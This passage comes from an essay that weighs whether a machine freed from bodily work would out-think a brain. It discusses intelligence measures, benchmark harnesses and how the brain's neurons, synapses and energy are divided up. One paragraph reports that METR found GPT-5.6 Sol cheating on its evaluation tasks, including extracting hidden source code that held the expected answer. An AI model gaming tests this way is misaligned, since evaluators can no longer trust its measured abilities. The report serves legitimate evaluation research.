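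*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. It describes an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. The right action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always as high as possible, and the wrong one leads to "hell", where it is always zero. On some reference machine, this environment is so simple that it gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. Any action can be made the right one, even one that AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, would not choose. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing at all, some reference machine gives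 it a score very close to the highest possible.

No one would choose these reference machines in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principle that rules them out. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of standard is also arbitrary. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

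When comparing brains and machines, close cases matter more than contrived ones. If a person does better in some environments and a machine in others, which of them is more intelligent depends on the weights given to those environments, and a fairly ordinary change of reference machine could reverse the order. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Without that reason, the weights are a choice about which environments matter.

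### Learning efficiently

Skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a designer can build it in or produce it with large amounts of training data. The AI researcher François Chollet made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He proposed measuring how efficiently a system gains new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice, with more credit for tasks very different from those it practised. Suppose two students get the same score on a Portuguese exam. One already spoke Spanish and studied for 50 hours, and the other spoke only Japanese and studied for 100. They have the same skill, but the Japanese speaker may well be the better learner.

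A series of tests called ARC-AGI follows this approach. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover how each game works and what its goal is, then plan how to reach it.

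ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

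By this count the machine learns more efficiently than people. But the count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out each player's earlier preparation. Astra had gone through extensive training, and the human testers had a childhood of experience and brains shaped by evolution. If training counts as experience, like a childhood, Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If it counts as prior knowledge, like the results of evolution, it is unclear how to put a number on either. ARC Prize tries to avoid the problem by using games that require only very basic knowledge. This helps, but one player may still be better prepared to learn unfamiliar games.

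Whether the brain or the machine is the more efficient learner depends on which resource is counted, and actions are only one of them. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. The run in which Astra beat the human baseline on so many levels cost $17,332. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the second covers many games and much more than electricity. Still, the gap is large enough that the brain very probably learns more per unit of energy, while the machine learns more per action.

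### Tests designed for people

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for over a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of this tendency. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a model of human abilities with g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, such as reasoning, short-term memory, and reading and writing, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those.

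Because g summarises how people *differ*, it can miss abilities that nearly everyone shares. If all adults could recognise a chair equally well, tests of chair recognition would contribute nothing to g, even if the task used much of the brain. A high g therefore does not show how much computing a brain does.

An IQ score is also relative to a group. Test-makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and, in the United States, about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Legg and Hutter point out that this scaling would work badly for machines, whose abilities may differ by many orders of magnitude and change with every advance in technology. Some tasks would also have to be dropped, because remembering numbers and doing arithmetic help distinguish people but are trivial for a computer. Tests for animals raise similar problems. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much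 more easily by smell than by their other senses.

A fixed standard avoids the problem of a changing comparison group. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It uses adapted human tests to score ten abilities out of 10 each, so a total of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing. It received 4 each for working memory, vision and recalling what it had learned, 3 for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only these two models, so the scores do not show how newer models such as Astra would perform.

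Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to test the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. That is a sensible choice for testing software, but it causes a problem for the full-capacity argument. Comparing scores on such a test with the capacity of the whole brain includes the capacity used to run the body but gives no credit for running it, so the brain will look inefficient even if it both thinks and runs the body well.

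Including speed causes a different problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned their 3 points for reading, writing and calculating quickly. Faster hardware could raise a model's score on this part of the test without improving its answers. To that extent, the fifth premise of the full-capacity argument, that more capacity yields more intelligence, would be true by definition. Legg and Hutter's formula does not include speed, so the ranking of two systems could depend on which measure is used.

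Equal weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing memories would get 9 points towards its total for speed, even though it could retain nothing new between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects to averaging because it assumes that great strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

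It is also unclear what sort of performance should count. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition doesn't state whether it is enough for a machine to perform well when prompted. People notice problems as well as solve them, while a machine that only answers questions leaves the noticing to its users.

### What "twice as intelligent" could mean

A ten-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram bag, and the ratio is the same in pounds. Ratios of mass make sense because mass has a true zero and a unit that means the same everywhere on the scale. But most scores on mental tests only rank those who take them. The following invented results show why this matters. Each test has 100 questions, and compute is the rate at which each system works, with the person's rate set at 1.

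| System | Compute | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Easy score ÷ compute | Hard score ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Machine A | 1 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Machine B | 4 | 90 | 40 | 22.5 | 10 |

Machine B scores highest on both tests, followed by the person and then machine A. But machine B scores twice as high as machine A on the easy test and eight times as high on the hard test. The choice of questions determines both ratios, so neither is the true ratio of the machines' intelligence. For the same reason, the results can't show that intelligence is proportional to compute. Machine B has four times as much compute as machine A, and a test-maker could make it score exactly four times as high by adjusting the mix of easy and hard questions.

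The last two columns divide each score by compute, which is one way to compare how intelligent the systems are for their size. Machine B falls from first place to last on the easy test and ties with the person on the hard test. By this measure, extra compute lowers a system's rating unless its score rises at least in proportion. A machine that already answers 60 questions out of 100 can't double its score, so doubling its compute makes it "less intelligent" even if it then answers all 100.

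When a measure divides by capacity, the full-capacity argument also depends on whether it counts total capacity or only the capacity used on the problems. Both ways of counting are correct, but they answer different questions. Suppose a brain uses half its capacity for thought, and a machine with the same total capacity uses all of it and solves twice as many problems. The machine then solves twice as many problems per unit of total capacity, but the same number as the brain per unit of capacity used on the problems.

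The first IQ scores were ratios. Testers estimated a child's mental age, meaning the age at which a typical child would perform equally well, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since abandoned the idea of mental age, which never made sense for adults. A modern IQ of 140 doesn't mean that someone is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

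Time seems to offer a way around this, because an hour is the same length for everyone. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. A four-hour horizon is therefore twice as long as a two-hour one. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs.

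But the ratio still depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by a factor of about 2.4 for one version and 3.6 for the other, although the models had not changed. Nobody has shown, for any set of tasks, that handling tasks twice as long takes twice the intelligence.

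So the algebra behind the full-capacity argument can't determine how much *more intelligent* a machine would be. Twice the capacity for thought could make it slightly or vastly better than a person at solving problems, depending on the kind of problem.

### How the test conditions change the score

Even a ranking requires some agreement about test conditions. To take ARC-AGI-3, a model needs a harness, software that passes it the state of the game, sends back its moves and determines what it can remember between moves. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for Astra of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

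With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own software does. The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", well above its best Standard score, which it achieved at the maximum reasoning setting. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

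Comparisons can go wrong when readers don't know about the harness. The technology site TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the older model had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

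OpenAI had already complained about the Standard conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness then in use discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the point that the harness affects scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with Strands' own harness, compared with an official 30.16 per cent. This claim calls for more caution because the company is describing its own product.

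ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Comparing machines with people on equal terms is harder. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that discards a machine's reasoning denies it a kind of memory that people always have. But ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so a harness that lets the machine write and run its own programs gives it an advantage over them.

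A typical person may also score well below 100 per cent, even though people can solve all the games. Using ARC Prize's records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games under the rules for machines, which compare the number of actions with the human baseline. A machine that scores 60 per cent could therefore do worse than the best human play but better than the average tester.

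Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people at most about a day, so the last estimate is far longer than any task in the test. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

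All three estimates come from the same model on the same set of tasks, and they differ mainly in what they treat as the goal. If the goal was to pass, finding the hidden answer was an effective way to achieve it, and Legg and Hutter's formula would count it as a success like any other. But Sol failed if the goal was to write the program that the task described. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals can't settle which estimate is right, because someone has to specify the goals first.

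### When different tests agree

These difficulties may matter less in practice than in theory, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. METR had no robust horizon for Sol, but it relied on this tendency to conclude, from other test results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the abilities of many AI systems rose closely with the compute used to train them.

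The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this agreement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculates it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years, so a single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Few models have been tested on all 41, so the index relies on overlaps between the sets of models tested on each benchmark. For example, if some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which allows comparison of models that have no benchmark in common.

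For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows what score to expect from a model with a given ECI. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

where x is the model's ECI, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ECI equals the difficulty should get half the marks. On any one benchmark, each additional point of ECI multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, so differences in ECI have a fairly definite meaning.

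Ratios of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are not meaningful because the index's zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 and GPT-5 nano about 139, a difference of roughly 2 per cent. Yet on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 mini scored 19 per cent, more than twice GPT-5 nano's 8 per cent.

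The index is good evidence that it is meaningful to call one AI model more capable than another. If the benchmarks ranked the models in completely different orders, no single scale could fit them. The index also weakens the objection that every ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of tests, at least for models that are far apart on it.

People and AI models can each be ranked consistently among themselves without belonging on the same scale. A common scale works only if the tasks that are hard for one group are mostly hard for the other too, and for people and machines this often fails. Most people easily remember what happened last week but struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers, whereas GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The consistent ranking of AI models may also be partly due to the similar ways in which companies build and train them, just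 as g describes one species.

If a machine did at least as well as a person on every task, under conditions that both sides accepted as fair, it would rank at least as high however the tasks were weighted. Otherwise, the full-capacity argument is strongest when it compares a system with itself. We don't need a common scale of intelligence to ask whether a brain would solve more problems if it had less bodily work to do, or whether a machine solves more when it can use more of its capacity, because each question compares performance on the same task.

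## How much of the brain serves the body

The second premise of the full-capacity argument is that much of a brain's capacity goes on running the body. Nobody can measure this share, the b in the algebra above, directly, because instruments can show how many cells a piece of brain tissue contains or how much energy it uses, but not what the tissue is for. The best substitute is to tally the neurons, synapses or energy use of each region, then judge how much of that region's work is for the body. The estimates differ greatly depending on which quantity researchers tally.

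### Counting neurons

For years textbooks said the brain had 100 billion neurons, usually without citing a source. Azevedo and colleagues published the first direct count for whole human brains in 2009. They broke the tissue down into an even suspension, so that small samples would be representative, and counted the cell nuclei that carried a marker for neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) gives their results for the two largest structures, and BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain* adds the figure for the rest of the brain.

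| Region | Share of the brain's mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 82% | 16 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69 billion | 80% |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | about 0.7 billion | 0.8% |

Doctors have traditionally regarded the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head beneath the cortex, as an organ of movement. If it only controls movement, then at least 80 per cent of the brain's neurons serve the body, and a machine of the same capacity would have at least five times as much available for thinking as the brain does. At first sight, this is the best evidence for the premise.

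The well-known count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, which had between about 79 and 95 billion neurons each. With so few brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

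Counts for the cortex vary too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Even with 21 billion in the cortex, the cerebellum's 69 billion would be about three-quarters of the total, so these doubts don't change the budget much.

### Counting synapses

A neuron's contribution to the brain's computing depends on its connections, and most neurons in the cerebellum have very few. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average of about 7,000 synapses per neuron in the cortex, and a total of 150 trillion. Nearly all the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about five inputs each, or some 350 billion in total. The cerebellum also has about 15 million much larger Purkinje cells, which have perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each and add between 150 billion and 1.5 trillion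 to the total.

The whole cerebellum would then have fewer than 2 trillion synapses, roughly 1 per cent as many as the cortex. If the cortex averaged 1,000 synapses per neuron, the cerebellum's share could be about a tenth. So the cerebellum has 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but only between 1 and 10 per cent of its synapses. Carlsmith's main estimate of the brain's computing relies on the number of spikes that arrive at synapses, so synapses are a better guide to b than neurons are. The cerebellum's share of the computing would be higher if its synapses received spikes much more often than those in the cortex.

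### Dividing up the cortex

Since the cortex has most of the synapses, b depends mainly on how much of the cortex serves the body. Area is a rough guide to this. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18 per cent of the cortex, while other rough estimates reach 30 per cent. Hearing takes perhaps 7 or 8 per cent and smell 2 or 3. Touch and movement each use a strip over the top of the brain and the areas next to it, and each probably takes up less than a tenth of the cortex. If the senses together take 35 to 50 per cent and movement takes a tenth, that leaves 40 to 55 per cent for the association areas, which combine information from several senses and handle much of language, planning and memory.

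The estimates for vision differ partly because it is unclear where vision ends. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, an informal calculation, gives about 280 million neurons for the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, less than 2 per cent of the cortex's total. Later areas detect depth and movement and identify objects, and those that recognise faces or printed words are doing something close to remembering and reading.

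A region's share of the brain can also differ from the share of a machine's resources needed for the same job. Byrnes thinks the first visual area consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a tiny part of the view and having to learn separately how to detect edges. Many image-recognition programs store one set of numbers for detecting edges and apply it everywhere in the picture. They still have to do the arithmetic for every part of the picture, but they need far less memory than the brain's arrangement would suggest.

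### Counting energy

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, put the brain's power use at about 17 watts. The grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and synapses, uses about 70 per cent of its energy for signalling, mostly across synapses. The rest goes to general upkeep and to maintaining the voltage that a neuron needs before it can fire. The white matter consists mainly of long insulated fibres and uses only 18 per cent of its energy for signalling.

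These figures break down the energy by what cells use it for, so they don't show whether the work serves the body. A synapse needs much the same chemistry whether it helps to move a finger or check a proof. However, differences between regions count against the premise, because signalling uses up to 67 per cent more energy in the frontal and parietal areas that support complex thought than in the areas for sensation and movement.

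Another approach is to measure how much more energy the brain uses when someone thinks hard. Jamadar and colleagues, citing earlier research, give an increase of about 5 per cent over rest, which is less than one watt. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) reports that only a few studies have measured the whole brain, and their results range from no significant change to an increase of about 10 per cent. A region busy with a task may use up to 50 per cent more energy, but other regions often use less at the same time. Professional chess players measured in a laboratory did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting and resting, despite a popular claim that players burn 6,000 calories a day during tournaments.

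Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault, who believes that the brain's energy is "mostly spent on managing your body", including co-ordinating the organs and getting around in a complicated environment. He speculates that most of the resting energy goes on predicting what will happen next, so that the body can prepare for it. This does not establish that thought takes 5 per cent of the brain's energy and the body takes the other 95.

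The 5 per cent figure can't establish this. People lying in a scanner with nothing to do still remember, plan and daydream, which are all forms of thought. Neurons also need energy to stay alive and ready, and some of their spontaneous firing may be needed to prevent toxic by-products from building up. The extra 5 per cent is only the energy used for thinking harder. The resting total already includes the energy a brain needs to be able to think at all. Quanta Magazine notes that researchers don't know precisely how the brain allocates that total. Even if Theriault is right about prediction, a good model of the world is useful for thought as well as for the body.

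### Organs, movement and the senses

Running the body can mean keeping the organs working, moving the limbs or perceiving the world, and these take very different amounts of brain.

The centres that regulate breathing, heartbeat, temperature and hunger lie mostly in the brainstem and the hypothalamus. Both belong to the "rest of the brain" in the table above, which has only 0.8 per cent of the brain's neurons and includes structures with other jobs, such as the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. Keeping the organs working therefore seems to take less than 1 per cent of the brain's neurons. Even if every neuron in this group had as many synapses as a neuron in the cortex, the group would have only about 4 per cent as many synapses as the cortex. Some areas of the cortex also monitor the organs, so the true share may be a little higher, but breathing and heartbeat contribute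 very little to b.

Movement takes more, partly because it has to be fast. A computer with weak hardware can often take longer over a problem, but someone who trips has a fraction of a second to recover, so the circuits for balance must be large enough to finish their calculations in that time. Some of this work happens outside the brain, in the spinal cord, which handles simple reflexes and carries commands to the muscles. *Brain death criterion and organ donation* puts the spinal cord at about 100 million neurons, roughly a thousandth as many as the brain has. Within the brain, movement uses perhaps a tenth of the cortex, parts of some deeper structures, and some or all of the cerebellum.

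Perception takes the largest share, at 35 to 50 per cent of the cortex, but much of this work also serves thought. Someone proving a theorem has to read it, and may draw a diagram and study it. Visual areas can also help with non-visual tasks, as they do in some people born blind. A machine that receives the theorem as typed text avoids most of the work of perception, but it has to do that work to read an X-ray or find a crack in a bridge. How much of perception belongs in b therefore depends on the task.

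### What the cerebellum does

The cerebellum is the hardest part of the brain to classify. The traditional view that it coordinates movement comes from patients with damage to it. They can still move, but their movements are clumsy and badly timed, they overshoot when they reach for things, and their speech may slur. Elephants provide some support for this view. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. That is about 40 neurons in the cerebellum for each neuron elsewhere in the brain, compared with about four in people. They suggest that the elephant's unusual number might be related to specialised sensation and movement, for which the trunk is an obvious candidate.

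Other evidence connects the cerebellum with language and reasoning. Damage to some parts of it can make it hard to plan, find words or solve abstract problems, sometimes with little effect on movement. Large parts of it also exchange signals with the association areas of the cortex. Herculano-Houzel found that species with more neurons in the cortex also tend to have more in the cerebellum, while numbers in the rest of the brain grow more slowly. This suggests that the two structures work together, though not necessarily on thought, since a larger cortex might also control movement in finer detail. People born without a cerebellum can usually learn to walk and talk, so neither movement nor speech depends on it completely.

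Both views could be right. The cerebellum has much the same wiring throughout, so it may do one kind of calculation for many parts of the brain. Byrnes suggests that the whole cerebellum is a "massive workaround" for the slowness of nerve signals. A tennis player would swing too late if the arm had to wait for signals about the ball to travel from the eyes to the cortex and for a command to travel from there to the arm. If the cerebellum learned to predict the command, it could send it early. Prediction might also speed up thinking, in which one area of the cortex often has to wait for another.

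Byrnes says the cerebellum has half the brain's neurons, while the counts put it at 80 per cent, but his point doesn't depend on the number. If he is right, a machine with fast circuits could do without a cerebellum even if it had a body to run. That saving would come from the speed of the machine's signals, so it would not belong in b.

### Why seeing and moving feel easy

In the 1980s Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at draughts or in intelligence tests, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, because most people would guess that playing chess takes more computation than seeing a cup.

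Seeing takes far more computation than multiplying large numbers by hand. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 multiplications of single digits and about as many additions. A small picture, 512 dots wide and 512 high, has about 262,000 dots. A program that looks for edges by comparing each dot with its eight neighbours, ten times a second, has to make about 21 million comparisons a second, and finding edges is only the first step in seeing. The multiplication feels harder because people have to do it one conscious step at a time. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough to evolve large, specialised machinery that works without conscious effort, whereas abstract reasoning is recent.

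Byrnes describes a disagreement that depends on this difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a mind with human ability and speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine control of movement. A critic replied that even a few operations on every pixel of a live video would exceed the chip's clock speed. This objection, which Byrnes finds plausible, rules out the chip because of the computation needed for vision alone, without counting any for reasoning.

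Christiano remarked in 2018 that a machine with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than a person. Byrnes checked this roughly and thinks a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at that level, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses.

Even successful image-recognition programs do only part of what the visual cortex does. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* set out to compare such a program with the brain but concluded that the two were not doing the same job. The program handled images of about 250,000 pixels, while the eye has 120 million rods, one type of light-sensitive cell. The brain also assembles blurred glimpses into a scene and tracks how the scene changes.

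Moravec's paradox supports the premise by giving a reason to think perception and movement need a large part of the brain. It is weaker evidence that thought needs only a small part. Chess has a few exact rules, but a conversation about medicine or politics requires a lot of knowledge. Language models that can hold such a conversation may have thousands of times as many parameters as the chess network.

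### The share that the premise can claim

The next table combines these estimates. It assumes that each part of the cortex has synapses in proportion to its area, so the synapse figures are especially rough.

| Part of the budget | Share of neurons | Share of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the organs working | under 1% | up to 4% |
| Areas of the cortex for movement | 2% | about 9% |
| Cerebellum | 80% | 1–10% |
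| Areas of the cortex for perception | 7–10% | 30–48% |
| Association areas of the cortex | 8–10% | 35–52% |

If running the body means only keeping the organs working and controlling movement, b is about 14 to 23 per cent of synapses, even with the whole cerebellum assigned to movement. A machine of equal capacity would then have 1.2 to 1.3 times as much capacity for thought as the brain. Including all of perception raises b to between about a half and two-thirds, and the machine would then have two to three times as much.

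The share of the brain that serves the body reaches nine-tenths, the share needed for a tenfold advantage, only if one counts neurons instead of synapses, assigns the whole cerebellum to the body, and assumes that perception contributes nothing to thought. The body's share also can't explain why language models work with so few parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and the brain has 150 trillion synapses, more than 99 per cent of the synapses would have to serve the body to account for the difference.

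Byrnes guesses a factor of two for smell and other irrelevant processing, which would make b about one half. He doesn't derive the figure, so it doesn't independently confirm the budget, and smell alone would account for very little of it. Still, one half is a reasonable upper limit for a task that makes little use of the senses. For organs and movement alone, b is nearer 15 per cent. Across this range, the machine would have 1.2 to 2 times as much capacity for thought as a brain of the same size.

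## Whether a brain freed from bodily work would think better

The third premise of the full-capacity argument is that any capacity a brain uses for the body is lost to thought. This is true only if bodily and mental work draw on the same resource, and only if thought would improve with more of it. A car's headlights and radio both run off the battery, but switching off the headlights doesn't make the radio sound better, because the radio already has all the current it can use.

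Psychologists have tested the first condition by having people do bodily and mental work at the same time. The second is harder to test because nobody can take a healthy brain out of its body.

### Thinking while walking or balancing

In a dual-task experiment, people do two tasks separately and then together. If someone recalls 20 words from a list while sitting and 18 while walking, their recall is 10 per cent lower while walking.

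Kerr, Condon and McDonald (1985) had blindfolded students stand with one foot directly in front of the other, which makes it hard to keep still. The students memorised either the positions of numbers in an imagined grid or similar non-spatial material. They made more mistakes with the grid when standing than when sitting, but did equally well with the other material. Balancing therefore seems to compete with spatial thinking, not thinking in general, for a shared resource much narrower than the brain's whole capacity.

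Moving the body takes more attention when bodily control begins to fail. Lundin-Olsson and colleagues (1997) walked with 58 elderly people in sheltered housing and noted who stopped walking when a conversation began. Ten of the 12 who stopped had a fall in the next six months, compared with 11 of the other 46. For those who stopped, staying on their feet apparently took some of the attention they needed for talking.

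Walking can also improve thinking. Schaefer and colleagues (2010) gave children and young adults a memory test on a treadmill, and both groups did better when walking at a comfortable speed than when sitting. A likely reason is that light exercise makes people more alert. These experiments measure only the net effect, so the benefit of alertness could hide some interference from walking, but that interference can't be very large for a healthy adult on a flat floor.

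Much of the routine work doesn't need the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. *Time, control, and the nervous system* (2025) describes circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord that can control walking, chewing and swallowing by themselves. Animals can still do all three after surgeons disconnect the cerebrum, although their movements are stereotyped and adapt poorly to changes around them. Someone walking down a corridor can probably leave most of the work to circuits like these, but someone crossing wet rocks needs more help from the cerebrum and is likely to stop talking.

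### When two decisions overlap

A simpler experiment shows more clearly what people can't do at once. A participant hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Then a letter appears, and the participant presses a key to show which letter it is. The key press takes its normal time when the letter comes a second after the tone, but it is often delayed by 0.3 seconds or more when the gap is a twentieth of a second. This delay, which psychologists call the psychological refractory period, occurs even though one task uses the ears and voice and the other uses the eyes and hands.

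The usual explanation is that people can perceive two things at once and carry out two movements at once, but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that in each task perception takes 100 milliseconds, the decision 200 and the movement 100. The decision about the tone then lasts from 100 to 300 milliseconds after the tone. If the letter appears at 50 milliseconds, the participant has perceived it by 150 but can't begin deciding about it until 300, so the key press is 150 milliseconds late.

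This explanation predicts that making the letter faint won't slow the key press. If a faint letter takes an extra 50 milliseconds to perceive, the participant is ready to decide at 200 milliseconds instead of 150, but still can't start until 300. Without the tone, the faintness would slow the same response by 50 milliseconds. Experiments have largely confirmed this. On a rival account, people make both decisions at once and divide a limited capacity between them, which would explain why the first response sometimes slows down too. With enough practice, some people can reduce the delay to almost nothing, so the limit isn't completely fixed.

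*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) treats the delay as evidence that the central part of human thinking is strictly serial. This matters for the third premise because the delay occurs whether or not the decision causing it is about the body. Deciding where to put a foot can hold up a decision about a chess move, but so can deciding what to have for lunch. Someone sitting at a desk makes few decisions about their body, so they would gain little from not having to make any.

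### Brain tissue that the body no longer uses

Dual-task experiments test only whether tasks compete from moment to moment, not whether brain tissue with no bodily work to do would take up thinking. The closest test of that is blindness from birth, which leaves the visual cortex, 18 to 30 per cent of the whole cortex, without signals from the eyes.

In blind people, the visual cortex takes on other work. Brain scans in the 1990s showed that it was active when they read Braille, an alphabet of raised dots. This activity could have been a side effect, so Cohen and colleagues (1997) disrupted the visual cortex with brief magnetic pulses. People blind from an early age then made more mistakes reading Braille, but sighted people made no more mistakes than usual identifying raised letters by touch. Hamilton and colleagues (2000) described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille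 after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, though she could still feel the dots. Later scans found that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind also respond to the grammar and meaning of spoken sentences.

If people born blind used their whole visual cortex for thinking, they would have between a third and three-quarters more cortex for it than sighted people, based on the earlier estimate that association areas take up 40 to 55 per cent of the cortex. They tend to be better at some things, such as remembering lists of words and feeling fine patterns, but they use these skills constantly, so practice may explain part of the difference. Researchers have not established any general advantage in reasoning, and one in proportion to the extra cortex would be easy to notice.

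The comparison is complicated because blind people also lose a rich source of information, and many have had worse schooling. Intelligence tests for them leave out the visual questions, so their total scores can't be compared directly with those of sighted people. Some of the freed cortex also takes on other sensory work, processing touch and hearing. A modest benefit to thought could therefore exist without showing up in the comparison.

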